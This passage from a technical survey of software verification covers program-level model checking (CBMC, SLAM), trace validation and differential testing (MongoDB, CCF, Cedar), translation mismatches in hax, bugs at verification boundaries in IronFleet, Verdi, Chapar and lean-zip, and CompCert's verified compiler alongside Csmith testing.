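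Twelve weeks of hand translation for 3,000 lines is expensive, and the translation is out of date as soon as the code changes. Program-level model checking applies the search to the source code itself. CBMC, a model checker for C, does this by turning a program into one large logical formula. Take a loop that clears the first n elements of an array a, which has three elements:

```
i = 0;
while (i < n) {
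    a[i] = 0;
    i = i + 1;
}
```

CBMC replaces the loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, each guarded by the condition i < n. It also inserts a check that every array access stays within bounds. After the last copy it adds an unwinding assertion, which states that the loop would now stop. A solver then looks for a value of n that makes any check fail. With two copies, i takes the values 0 and 1, and the solver has to satisfy

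(0 < n and 0 ≥ 3) or (1 < n and 1 ≥ 3) or 2 < n.

With two copies, neither array access can fail, but n = 3 satisfies 2 < n, so the unwinding assertion fails and two copies are too few. With three copies, the assertion fails for n = 4. With four copies, the solver finds that n = 4 makes the program write to a[3], which is outside the array. Without the unwinding assertion, a check with three copies would have reported no problem, although the program has a fault on the fourth pass.

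Suppose the rest of the program never calls this code with n above 3. An engineer can state this in a test harness, a small program that sets up the inputs and calls the code under analysis. Three copies of the loop body are then enough for the unwinding assertion to hold, and every array access is within bounds, so the result is a proof for all permitted values of n. The proof depends on the claim about the callers, which CBMC has not checked.

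CBMC represents a 32-bit integer as 32 Boolean variables, so its arithmetic has the same limits as the machine's. It can therefore report an overflow like the one in Bloch's binary search.

SLAM, a tool from Microsoft Research, can handle loops without a fixed bound. Its developers, Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani, illustrated it with a device driver that must alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock. In simplified form:

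```
do {
    acquire();
    old = n;
    if (request()) {
        release();
        n = n + 1;
    }
} while (n != old);
release();
```

SLAM begins with an abstract program that tracks only whether the driver holds the lock and allows every test to be true or false. It searches this program and finds a path on which no request arrives, the loop repeats, and the driver acquires a lock that it already holds. SLAM then checks the path against the real code and finds it impossible, because n still equals old if no request arrives, so the loop cannot repeat. It adds the fact "n equals old" to the abstract program and searches again. Now a pass without a request exits the loop with the lock held, and a pass with a request repeats the loop with the lock free, so every call is legal however many times the loop runs.

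This abstraction adds behaviours and never removes any, so it can cause false alarms but cannot hide a violation. The Ames group built a similar tool for Java. Their handwritten model of the Remote Agent deadlock had counted events only modulo 3, a shortcut they had not proved safe. The tool replaced the counters with conditions such as "the recorded count equals the current count". A new event makes this condition false if it was true. If it was already false, the abstract program allows either value, which covers whatever the real counters do.

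The same group's Java PathFinder originally translated Java programs into SPIN's language. A later version runs Java bytecode, the compiled form of a Java program, on its own virtual machine. Wherever more than one thread could run next, the virtual machine saves the state, follows one choice, and later returns to try the others. Running bytecode directly removes the translation step, but calls to code outside the virtual machine still need handwritten substitutes.

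Microsoft and Amazon have both reported results on production code. Microsoft made SLAM the core of its Static Driver Verifier, and Ball, Vladimir Levin and Rajamani reported in 2011 that the verifier had found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers during the development of Windows 7, after Microsoft had used its other tools on them. In 2018 Byron Cook and colleagues at Amazon described a CBMC proof that the initial boot code in Amazon's data centres is memory safe, meaning that it never reads or writes outside the memory it is allowed to use. They first had to extend CBMC, because boot code controls devices by reading and writing particular memory addresses and takes its memory layout from a linker script, which is not part of the C source.

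These results still depend on models, but the models describe the program's surroundings rather than the program itself. A driver calls Windows, so Static Driver Verifier needs stubs, short pieces of code that stand in for the operating system. If a stub can return any value, the search covers everything the real system might do, but it may raise false alarms. Limiting the stub to sensible values makes the search miss any fault that an unexpected value would trigger. Each tool also has a model of memory. SLAM assumes that arithmetic on a pointer never leaves the object it points into, so it cannot find overruns like the one CBMC found in the array example. Many checkers of concurrent programs assume that every thread sees all writes to memory in the same order, which real processors do not guarantee.

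### Testing code against a separate model

Engineers who build distributed systems, in which many machines exchange messages, often check a short handwritten specification and look separately for evidence that the code follows it. Many write the specification in TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and permitted actions. *Conformance Checking at MongoDB* (Davis, 2025) describes two experiments from 2020 in which engineers at MongoDB, a database company, tested whether code followed its specification.

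Davis and a colleague tried trace validation. They recorded the sequence of states during test runs of the database server and used a model checker to test whether the specification allowed it. Each run tests the inclusion beh(code) ⊆ beh(specification) for one behaviour of the code. After ten weeks they gave up without matching any trace. They had spent a month finding a way to record a consistent snapshot of a program in which many threads change the state at once. Their specification also treated a change of leader among the servers as instantaneous, while in the code the old leader steps down before the new one takes over. They knew about this simplification and tried to correct for it in the recorded traces, but never succeeded.

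Their colleague Max Hirschhorn worked in the opposite direction, generating tests from a specification for code that merges conflicting edits made on different mobile devices. He transcribed the code's rules for arrays from C++ into TLA+, which exposed an infinite recursion in the algorithm itself. The model checker then listed all 4,913 behaviours for three devices that each make one edit to a three-element array, and a program turned each behaviour into a test. Together these tests exercised every branch of the C++ code, compared with 21% for the handwritten tests and 92% for millions of randomly generated runs. The generated tests do not cover longer arrays or longer sequences of edits. *Design and Modular Verification of Distributed Transactions in MongoDB* (Schultz and Demirbas, 2025) uses the same approach to test MongoDB's storage engine against a formal model of it.

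Microsoft had more success with trace validation. Its Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) keeps a tamper-evident record of transactions across several servers, and a ledger service that Microsoft sells depends on it. CCF uses a modified version of Raft, a protocol that servers use to agree on a single order of commands. Raft divides time into numbered terms, each with at most one leader. The leader copies commands to the other servers and treats a command as committed once a majority has stored it. No two servers may apply different commands at the same position in that order.

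Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, recorded only some of CCF's variables, at 15 points in the code. They ran their tests under a driver that gave all the servers one clock, which avoided much of MongoDB's difficulty with snapshots. Because the record is incomplete, many sequences of states could fit it. Let T be the set of those sequences and S the set of behaviours that the specification allows. The trace passes if

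T ∩ S ≠ ∅,

that is, if the specification allows at least one sequence that fits the record. The fewer variables the engineers record, the larger T becomes and the more easily a faulty run can pass.

Adding the logging took about a day. Getting most traces to pass took two engineer-months, because each mismatch could come from the code, the specification or the logging, and someone had to find out which. The work uncovered six serious bugs before they affected users:

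| Bug in CCF | How engineers found it |
|---|---|
| Servers counted votes across old and new memberships together, so two leaders could win the same term | 48 hours of model checking on a 128-core machine |
| A leader could commit entries from earlier terms without a check that Raft requires | Comparing the code with the specification by hand |
| A leader could advance its record of committed entries after a rejection | A trace mismatch, then simulation of the corrected specification |
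| A server could discard committed entries | Failed validation of a trace from an existing test |
| A server could confirm entries that might conflict with the leader's | Work on the trace for the discarded entries |
| A server leaving the group could stop too early and leave the rest stuck | Simulation after making the specification more realistic |

An existing test had already triggered the discarded-entries fault but passed because its own checks were too weak. Trace validation exposed the fault because it compares every recorded state with the specification. The first repair for the missing Raft check passed all the tests, but months later simulation of a more accurate specification showed that the repair had broken something else.

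Model checking explored about 100 million states of CCF's specification, orders of magnitude more than the tests reached in the code. A specification that matches the code is therefore valuable, even though each trace confirms the match for only one run. Without trace validation, the engineers would have checked a specification that differed from CCF in ways they had not noticed.

### Cedar

Amazon's Cedar is a language for rules about who may do what in an application. A mistake in the program that evaluates these rules could give a stranger access to private data. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers modelled this program in Lean and proved properties of the model, for example that one applicable "forbid" rule always overrides any "permit" rules. The program that customers use is written separately, in Rust. The developers had considered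 compiling the Lean model and deploying the result, but expected it to be difficult to debug and maintain. They also judged that tools for proving Rust code correct were not yet adequate.

The developers use differential testing to connect the Lean model to the Rust code. Every day they run both on millions of randomly generated rules and requests and look for any difference in the answers. They also test properties of the Rust code directly, which covers parts that have no Lean model, such as the parser.

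| Method | What it checked | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The Lean model of the validator, which looks for type errors in rules | 4 |
| Differential testing | Access decisions in Rust and Lean | 6 |
| Differential testing | The validator in Rust and Lean | 4 |
| Property testing | Printing a rule and reading it back gives the same rule | 8 |
| Property testing | Rules that pass the validator cause no type errors | 3 |

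Testing found 21 bugs, 10 of them by comparing the Rust code with the Lean model. At least one of those 10 was in the model, which wrongly rejected the valid internet address "::". A proof about the model would have revealed this only if someone had thought to prove something about such addresses.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. One was an infinite loop in the validator, which they found only when they tried to prove in Lean that the validator always terminates. Random inputs almost never trigger this loop. The tests also missed a more worrying error in the Rust version of "in", the operator that tests whether a user belongs to a group. The operator is central to access decisions and the Lean model covers it, but the generator had not produced an input that exposed the difference between the Rust code and the model.

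The assurance given by millions of agreeing answers depends on the generator that produces the test inputs. If N independent random inputs produce no disagreement, one can be 95% confident that the chance of a disagreement on the next input is below about 3/N, or three in a million when N is a million. But this bound applies only to inputs from the same generator, and an attacker chooses inputs differently. In one typical run of Cedar's tests, 35.5% of the generated conditions were just "true" or "false" and tested very little. A new generator reduced this to 9.7%.

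Ng, Mittelman and colleagues (2026) report in *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* that Cedar's developers spent about six months on a first working test generator and have changed it almost every month since. Ng and colleagues derived a replacement automatically from a formal description of valid Cedar rules and proved statements about the probabilities of its outputs. For instance, at least 27% of the schemas it generates give the validator more than one combination of user type, action and resource type to check, if the settings allow such schemas. Such proofs rule out a generator that hardly ever produces the difficult cases, but they do not show that the Rust code and the Lean model agree.

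### Raft implementations

CCF's and Cedar's developers keep testing their code against their models, but many other teams implement a published protocol and rely on its proof. Raft, for example, has a TLA+ specification, a machine-checked proof and a well-known paper that explains how to implement it. In 2026, Lim and two colleagues at Antithesis, a company that sells a testing platform, reported bugs in every Raft implementation they had tested. None of the four they named has a machine-checked proof of its code, unlike Verdi's implementation of Raft.

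The Antithesis test sends random commands to three servers, each of which computes a running hash of the commands it has applied. If two servers have applied the same number of commands but have different hashes, Raft's central guarantee has failed. During the test, the platform delays messages and cuts network connections. Antithesis benefits commercially from such findings and has given details for only one implementation, HashiCorp Raft. It published the test program and the bug report for that implementation, so others can repeat the work.

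HashiCorp Raft had three bugs. The most serious could occur when a server leading term T was about to record a new command and a message arrived from the new leader of term T + 1. The Raft specification treats the handling of a message as a single uninterrupted step. HashiCorp's programmers had moved the handling of these messages to a separate thread for speed, so the term number could change while the main thread was still preparing the entry. The old leader would then label its command with term T + 1, which it did not lead. Raft treats two entries with the same position and term as identical, so servers could end up with different commands at that position without detecting the difference. As in Remote Agent, one thread acted on a check that another thread had just made out of date.

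The other two bugs involve features that the TLA+ specification leaves out. One blocks a server after a failed attempt to hand over leadership. The other can keep a server from ever catching up after it receives a snapshot, a compressed copy of the system's state. HashiCorp Raft would have avoided the snapshot bug if it had followed the Raft paper's rule to discard the server's old log. Lim concludes that formal methods alone cannot ensure that software works. That is true of a proof about the protocol, but a proof about HashiCorp's code would have had to cover the extra thread.

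### Translating source code for a prover

A tool that translates source code into a prover's language removes the need for a separate handwritten model. Cryspen's hax does this for Rust, and produced the F* code used in the libcrux proofs. A proof about the translation applies to the Rust program only if hax preserves the program's meaning. Nobody has proved that it does, so hax is part of the trusted base.

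*Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes three classes of mismatch between Rust programs and hax's translations. In one class, "translation infidelity", the translated program behaves differently from the original. Rust's arithmetic is an example. The translation follows the rule for debug builds, where an addition that overflows stops the program. In a release build, which users normally run, the result silently wraps round. A completed proof excludes overflow as long as callers respect the function's stated conditions. If an unverified caller breaks them, the release build can return a wrong answer that the model cannot represent.

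Another class consists of operations that the prover must assume are correct. Hax's F* library declared some operations, including the rotation of bits within a number, without defining what they compute. F* therefore could not distinguish a rotation by 16 places from one by 15, and would accept a cipher that rotated by the wrong number of places.

Kobeissi's remaining class, "specification gaming", covers annotations that add unproved facts. A developer can write an assumption that has no effect on the Rust program but becomes an axiom in F*. If the assumption is false, it can make everything after it provable, as the mistyped n < 0 did in Coq. Most proof tools allow this, so hax is not especially at fault, but the risk is a reason to search for such annotations before trusting a proof.

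Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* reports that three of Kobeissi's five example programs passed a full F* check despite the mismatch. The two that failed contain "while" loops. To prove that such a loop ends, F* needs a quantity that gets smaller on every pass, and if the developer does not supply one, hax uses the constant 0. Symbolic Software objects that F* then cannot prove anything about what the loop does, and blames the failed checks on an unrelated limitation of F*. But Cryspen's documentation for hax warns that the default quantity "always fails" and produces an error, so a developer who runs the full check should notice the problem. It can go unnoticed in projects that admit such modules without proof, as libcrux did. Symbolic Software accepts that hax does verify simpler code, such as loops with a fixed range and arithmetic with explicit bounds.

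In February, two months before Kobeissi's paper, Bhargavan wrote that users must trust hax, F* and the Rust compiler. Cryspen has since changed some of what the paper criticised. Cryspen's *This Month in Hax* (2026) lists a May change that gives left rotation a concrete definition in the F* library, though it does not mention the critique. Cryspen's *hax 0.4* (2026) announces a new route from Rust to Lean that bypasses the translation engine Kobeissi examined. This route uses Charon and Aeneas, which its users must trust instead.

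A new translator still needs a description of Rust's standard libraries, since nearly every Rust program calls them. Cryspen's *Core-models* argues that a verification project should state its assumptions about these libraries explicitly, and proposes writing the description in Rust. Developers could then test it against the real library on the same inputs, as Cedar's developers do with their Lean model.

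## Where verified code meets unverified code

A verified program depends on standard libraries, on the operating system that gives it files and network packets, and on the unverified code that calls its functions. The proof relies on assumptions about all of these, and if the real library, operating system or caller behaves differently, the program can fail even though its proof is valid. Such failures occur at the verification boundary, the line between code covered by machine-checked proof and code that people trust without one. The exploitable bugs in libcrux, for example, were in unverified code around the proved parts.

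### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. IronFleet uses the Paxos protocol, and Verdi uses Raft, to keep copies of a service on several servers in agreement. Chapar stores named values on several servers and guarantees only causal consistency, a weaker property under which anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause. In each system, a hand-written "shim layer" connects the proved code to the network and the disk.

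The team read the code and specifications and used fuzzing, running each program on many random or malformed inputs to provoke a fault. Their fuzzer disturbed network traffic and file operations. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. After more than eight months they had found 16 bugs: 11 in shim layers, 3 in verification tools and 2 in specifications. They found none in the proved protocols, although they had searched specifically for protocol bugs.

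One of the Verdi bugs involved TCP, a network protocol that delivers bytes in order but does not mark where one message ends and the next begins. The system call `recv` returns whatever bytes have arrived, so if a client sends a 100-byte request, `recv` may return only the first 60. Verdi's shim treated each result as a whole request, so it tried to decode the fragment and crashed the server. The fix is to buffer the bytes until the request is complete. The Raft proof could not expose this bug because the proved code receives a request only after the shim has decoded it.

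Chapar's servers send updates to each other over UDP, a simpler protocol that can lose a packet or deliver it twice. Each update carries a record of the earlier updates on which it depends, and a server applies it only after applying those. Fonseca and colleagues broke causal consistency with one duplicated packet:

| Step | Event | Value of "key" on C's server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client A sets "key" to "NA" | NA |
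| 2 | Client A sets "key" to "Request" | Request |
| 3 | Client B reads "Request" and sets "key-effect" to "Reply" | Request |
| 4 | The network delivers A's first update to C's server again | NA |
| 5 | Client C reads "Reply" from "key-effect", then reads "key" | NA |

Client C sees the reply but not the request that caused it. At step 4, C's server checks that it has applied everything the old update depends on. The check passes, so the server applies the update again and overwrites the newer value. The algorithm assumes a reliable network. Chapar's developers answered that causal consistency holds whenever communication meets their stated conditions. That describes the theorem correctly, but their own program used UDP, which does not meet those conditions.

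Eight of the other nine shim bugs also came from false assumptions about messages, files or sizes:

| System | What the shim's code took for granted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chapar | The network never loses a packet | One lost update could block later ones indefinitely |
| Chapar | A failed send leaves nothing behind | Remnants of an oversized message joined later messages, and servers stored data that no client had sent |
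| Verdi | Clients' text contains no spaces or line breaks | A client could make one command run as several |
| Verdi | Log entries on disk are always complete | After an interrupted write, the server crashed whenever it restarted |
| Verdi | Deleting the old snapshot before saving the new one is safe | A crash between the two steps lost data |
| Verdi | A snapshot that will not open does not exist | The server restarted without its earlier data |
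| Verdi | Every incoming packet fits the buffer | A server crashed while catching up with the others |
| Verdi | An outgoing packet can have any size | The leader stopped answering clients |

The remaining bug is harder to classify. To list the log entries that a slow server has missed, Verdi uses a function that calls itself once for each entry. The developers proved the function correct in Coq, which does not model the memory these calls use. The compiled program needs stack memory for each unfinished call, and when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the leader ran out of stack and crashed. The next leader could then crash too. Fonseca and colleagues count this as a fault in the runtime, the supporting software that a compiled program needs while it runs. But the code that crashed was generated from verified code, so their finding of no bugs in the proved parts holds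 only for the properties that the proofs cover, which do not include memory use.

The specification bugs did not make any server misbehave. IronFleet's servers filter out repeated requests, so a command takes effect only once even if a client sends it twice. The team disabled this filter by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification did not require the filter. IronFleet's developers said they had known this and that their definition of correctness did not include it, and they added a comment to the code. In Chapar, a check in an example client tested a condition that was always true at that point.

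The tool bugs were more alarming. IronFleet's build program read the verifier's first message and ignored a second one reporting that the prover had crashed, so it could accept any program, including one that asserted a falsehood. This was a practical risk because IronFleet's distribution combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which made the prover crash. In the third tool bug, a user who interrupted verification got a report that the files had passed.

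Fonseca and colleagues argue that bugs cluster at the boundary because the code there lacks redundancy. An error in proved code survives only if the specification or the verifier has a matching error that hides it, whereas one mistake in the shim is enough to break the system. Each project also wrote its own shim, so none benefited from other people using the same code. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs.

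Fonseca and colleagues also looked at a year of confirmed bug reports for four widely used systems without such proofs: LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. All four had protocol bugs, but these made up only 12 of the 555 reports, compared with 230 for storage on a single machine and 160 for management tools. A perfect protocol proof would have prevented about 2% of the reported bugs, though the count does not measure how much damage each bug did. They warn against comparing these totals with the 16 bugs they found in verified systems, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users.

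They also caution that three systems and 16 bugs are a small sample, and that they cannot know how many bugs they missed. They excluded the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware from the study. The results therefore support the claim that shims deserve more attention than proved protocols, but not the claim that shims are riskier than operating systems.

### Testing the assumptions

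The team turned its methods into a toolkit called PK, which detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Three small test programs call Verdi's shim directly, without the proved code. They check that messages arrive intact between servers and between clients and servers, and that the log survives a restart, as the proved code assumes. PK also includes a fuzzer that sits between the program and the operating system, where it duplicates and reorders packets, cuts disk writes short and returns errors that a real system might return. This approach takes less work than testing the whole system, because the protocol needs no further testing for the properties already proved.

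PK also tests verifiers by giving them programs that should fail verification. To test specifications, it disables random parts of the implementation and reruns the verifier. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may not require the disabled part. PK rediscovered IronFleet's optional filter this way, but needed an average of 8,015 attempts for one of the three functions involved, even though someone had specified which functions to alter.

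PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs, missing the stack overflow, the interrupted prover and the pointless check in Chapar's client. The team built PK after studying these bugs, so the result measures how well it covers known faults, not how many it would find in a new system.

Developers can also move the boundary. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT's lecture notes on the paper, recommends extending the proof to more of the shim or placing the boundary at a narrow interface where the assumptions are simple. The notes also report similar bugs in the unverified Haskell code of FSCQ, a verified file system. In one case, that code called the wrong generated function.

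### lean-zip

Nine years after Fonseca's study, an AI-written program had the same kind of problem. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), de Moura described how Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, had rewritten the compression library zlib in Lean with minimal human guidance. The result, lean-zip, passed zlib's existing tests. The AI also proved that for any data d shorter than 2³⁰ bytes (about a gigabyte) and any compression level,

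decompress(compress(d, level)) = d.

De Moura said the size limit came from how the AI had built the proof, and he expected such limits to disappear. In a later version, which Lean (2026) presented in June, the caller chooses a maximum output size, and the theorem holds whenever d fits within that size.

This equation covers only compressed data that lean-zip itself produced, and an attacker would send something else. The equation would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, so the evidence that lean-zip implements the zlib format has to come from the tests and other proofs.

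*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an April 2026 blog post by kirancodes, describes an attempt to break lean-zip with a Claude agent. Kirancodes first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours on compression, decompression and the unpacking of ZIP and tar archives. It also hand-wrote 48 files that imitated known attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 runs it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but found two bugs.

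Both bugs begin in the archive parser, about which nothing had been proved even in the original project. A ZIP file's header gives the compressed size of each item. The parser passed this number to Lean's file-reading function without comparing it with the size of the actual file. When the header of a 156-byte file gave a size of several exabytes, lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The `unzip` program rejects such a file.

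The second bug is in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. To hold n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory, where the extra 24 are for a header. It computes this sum in 64 bits, so the result wraps round at 2⁶⁴, much as 32-bit integers did in Bloch's binary search. If the file claims the largest possible size, n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23,

which the machine stores as 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes, too few even for the header, and then reads up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes from the file into that space. Whatever does not fit overwrites neighbouring memory, a fault that attackers can often exploit.

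The sum wraps only for the 24 values of n from 2⁶⁴ − 24 to 2⁶⁴ − 1. Slightly smaller values lead to an impossible memory request, which causes the crash already described. A program that picked sizes uniformly at random would almost never hit one of these 24, so finding this bug depends on deliberately trying extreme values.

Lean (2026) released a fix on 14 April that also adds overflow checks wherever the runtime reserves memory in a similar way. The oversized read now produces an out-of-memory error. The fix also protects other Lean programs, but lean-zip's parser still needs to check the header to reject such files properly.

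### Did verification work?

Kirancodes concluded that verification had made lean-zip remarkably robust, and that both bugs lay outside what the proofs cover. Several commenters on the programmers' forum Hacker News thought the post's title was misleading for that reason. One pointed out that fixing the runtime does not change the proof. Others replied that people run the whole program, so "the entire binary" is a fair target, and that someone whose money is stolen will not care which layer was at fault.

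The first view, that verification worked where people applied it, fits the results, but this experiment tests it only weakly. The tools that kirancodes lists detect crashes and misuse of memory, whereas the main theorem is about whether decompression returns the original data. Lean also prevents ordinary programs from reading or writing outside an array, even without proofs. The unverified parser, which is written in Lean, did not corrupt memory by itself; that required a fault in the C++ runtime. In its own assessment, the agent gave much of the credit to Lean's type system. To separate the effect of the proofs from that of the language, someone would have to run the same fuzzers on a similar Lean library without proofs and check its output as well as its use of memory.

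Fonseca's study is better evidence for this view, because the team looked for the kind of errors that the proofs were supposed to exclude. CompCert's record is also better evidence, because testers found bugs in its unproved front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

The second view is right about the harm to users. It also shows a weakness in de Moura's argument that if each component has a proof against a shared specification, the combination is correct by construction. This works when everything each component assumes about its neighbours has been proved. Neither lean-zip's parser nor Lean's runtime had such a proof, so the argument did not apply to the program that kirancodes tested.

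But as one commenter noted, judging a proof by the whole binary has no natural stopping point, since the operating system and the processor can fail too. A user needs to know which inputs reach which code. A program that uses lean-zip only to decompress data already in memory does not call the archive parser. Kirancodes wrote that the runtime bug affects every Lean program that allocates a byte array, but an attacker can exploit it only by making the program request one of those 24 enormous sizes. A program that used lean-zip to open ZIP files from strangers was exposed to both bugs.

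The language of a proof does not determine which tools users must trust. Amazon uses SampCert, a verified Lean library that generates random noise to protect personal data in statistics, in a commercial service. When some commenters doubted that anyone used compiled Lean code in production, they were given SampCert as an example. According to Lean, however, a custom tool extracts the deployed code without using the Lean compiler, so users have to trust that tool instead.

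### Boundaries in deployed systems

A broader survey suggests that lean-zip and Fonseca's three prototypes are not unusual. The January 2026 version of *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) covers 32 systems, including compilers, operating systems, aircraft software and a driverless shuttle at a Paris airport. In 22 of them, the developers had to depend on unverified elements, such as code generators, standard components and requirements written in ordinary language. This is probably an undercount, because the figure comes from limitations that the project teams reported. Even the Ironclad Apps team, which verified all the software on its servers, including the operating system and drivers, assumed that the hardware was correct.

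The survey describes a failure at this boundary in CoCon, a system that manages paper reviewing for academic conferences. CoCon's developers proved that its core does not reveal confidential information to the wrong people, then put the core inside an unverified web application. When a second conference used CoCon, a bug in the web interface made possible the privacy violations that the proof was meant to prevent. The survey states that the bug was unrelated to the verification. That is true of the core, but users could reach the core only through the web interface.

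The paper on CoSMed, a social network with the same design, argues that the guarantee for the core extends to the whole system because the web layer only passes requests back and forth. CoCon's bug is a reason to doubt such arguments when nobody has checked them. CoSMed's web layer also handles logins, and a mistake there could give one user another user's access even if the core had no errors.

Quark, a research web browser, has a safer arrangement than Verdi and Chapar, whose proofs needed the shim to behave correctly. Its developers proved security properties of an 859-line kernel that controls access to files, the network and the screen. About a million lines of unverified code, including the part that displays web pages, run in sandboxes and can act only by sending requests to the kernel. The proof assumes that an attacker may have taken over any of these unverified components. As long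 as the sandbox works, a bug in the page-display code therefore cannot violate the proved properties, for instance by sending one site's cookies to another. Users still have to trust the sandbox, the operating system and the compiler. Quark also loaded popular websites 24% more slowly than the unmodified browser engine.

Other teams reduced their reliance on unverified code by leaving features out. Huang and colleagues list five such teams, including the developers of the Eurofighter Typhoon's flight-control software and of the cryptographic library HACL*. They caution that published papers usually describe successes and that little information was available about what happened to systems after updates. For both reasons, the survey cannot show how often boundaries fail.

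HACL* is also on the survey's list of systems that depend on unverified elements. Its developers compile the generated C code with the unverified compiler GCC instead of CompCert, because GCC produces faster binaries.

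## From source code to binary: verified compilers

A proof about source code carries over to the binary only if the compiler preserves the program's behaviour. HACL*'s developers compiled their code with GCC, which added GCC to their trusted base, the set of components they assume to be correct. A compiler bug can break a proved program, which is called miscompilation. A compiler without bugs can also break a program that executes an operation whose effect the C standard leaves undefined, because the standard puts no limit on what such a program may do.

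Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, give a short example of miscompilation, here with different names:

```
int greater(void) {
    signed char a = 1;
    unsigned char b = 255;
    return a > b;
}
```

A function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255 should return 0, but the version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 compiled one such function to return 1 at every optimisation level. Proving the source code correct would not have prevented this error in the binary.

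The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, including reading through a null pointer and overflowing a signed integer. A compiler may optimise as if none of them happens. A programmer might test a signed integer x for overflow by checking whether x + 1 > x, expecting "false" when x is the largest integer and the sum wraps round. GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler replaced this test with "true", because signed overflow is undefined. In Google's Native Client, a sandbox for untrusted code, a routine cleanup of the source made the program shift a 32-bit integer by 32 places, which is also undefined. The compiler then turned a safety check into an instruction that does nothing. To prevent this, a source-level proof must also show that the program never executes an undefined operation.

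### CompCert's theorem

CompCert's developers address miscompilation by proving the compiler itself correct, once, for all programs. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), defines a program's observable behaviour as its sequence of inputs and outputs, together with whether it ends, runs forever or "goes wrong" by executing an undefined operation. Let S be a source program and C the code that the compiler generates from it. The theorem is:

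if the compiler translates S into C without reporting an error, and S cannot go wrong, then beh(C) ⊆ beh(S).

This is refinement under two conditions: compilation succeeds, and the source program S cannot go wrong. Because of the first, a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so only testing can show that CompCert accepts the programs people want to compile. Because of the second, whoever verifies the source must rule out undefined behaviour, since the theorem in this form guarantees nothing about the compiled program C if S can go wrong.

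The theorem requires inclusion, not equality, because C lets a compiler choose the order in which it evaluates parts of an expression, so the compiled program may have fewer behaviours than the source. Equality would also forbid useful optimisations. For example, the compiler may delete a division by zero whose result the program never uses, and the compiled program then runs safely although the source goes wrong.

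According to the current CompCert manual, the compiler's correctness theorem covers the translation from a syntax tree of the C program, after preprocessing and parsing, to a syntax tree of the assembly code. The observable behaviours in the theorem do not include running time or memory use.

### One proof for each pass

CompCert translates a program in 15 passes through eight intermediate languages, each with its own formal semantics. The developers proved that every pass preserves behaviour and, because refinement is transitive, combined these proofs into one theorem for the whole compiler. That theorem is stated using only the semantics of C and assembly, so people don't have to trust the eight intermediate definitions, even though the proofs use them.

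For most passes, the proof matches steps between corresponding states, as other refinement proofs do, but in the opposite direction. Whenever the program before the pass takes a step, the program after it can take one or more steps with the same inputs and outputs and reach a corresponding state. This direction is convenient because a single source operation often becomes several instructions, and the states between those instructions have no counterpart in the source. But it only shows that the compiled program can do what the source does, whereas the theorem needs the reverse. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2016) explain in *Lightweight Verification of Separate Compilation* how CompCert's developers obtain the reverse. Assembly code is deterministic, so it has only one behaviour for given inputs, and showing that the source allows this behaviour covers everything the compiled program can do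 with those inputs.

Some passes rely on algorithms that are hard to prove correct. Register allocation, for example, has to fit a program's many temporary variables into a processor's few registers. Take these three lines, and suppose that nothing uses a or b afterwards:

```
t1 = a + b
t2 = a - b
t3 = t1 * t2
```

After the first line, the program still uses a, b and t1, so they must occupy three different registers, say R1, R2 and R3. After the second line it no longer uses a, so t2 can reuse R1. In the version of CompCert that Leroy describes, an unverified helper chooses the registers. A checker, which Leroy proved correct in Coq, then tests whether any two variables that are needed at the same time share a register. If the helper put t1 in R1, t1 would overwrite a before the second line reads it. The checker would detect the conflict, and CompCert would stop with an error. A bug in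 the helper can therefore make compilation fail but cannot produce wrong code.

The proof of this pass depends on how corresponding states are defined. Leroy requires a variable's register to hold its value only if the program will still read that variable. Requiring this of every variable would fail after the second line, because R1 then holds t2 instead of a.

In 2009 the Coq development had 42,000 lines and had taken about three person-years. The compiler's algorithms made up 14% of it and the correctness proof 76%.

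### Csmith

Yang and colleagues tested compilers, including CompCert, with Csmith, which generates random C programs. Each program avoids undefined behaviour and prints a checksum of its global variables. The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If the checksums differed, at least one compiler was wrong, usually one whose checksum disagreed with the majority.

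Over three years, Yang et al. (2011) reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler development teams, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently generated wrong code for others. GCC's developers classed 25 of the bugs as release-blocking. Four of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs appeared even with optimisation switched off.

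CompCert also generated wrong code at first. In one test, version 1.6 for PowerPC processors compiled a function that returns the value of −1 <= (1 && x), where x is unsigned. The expression in brackets is a signed 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true. CompCert's code returned "false", as it would if the comparison were unsigned and −1 were converted to 4,294,967,295. This bug and five like it were in the unverified front end, and Leroy responded by extending the proof to cover such conversions.

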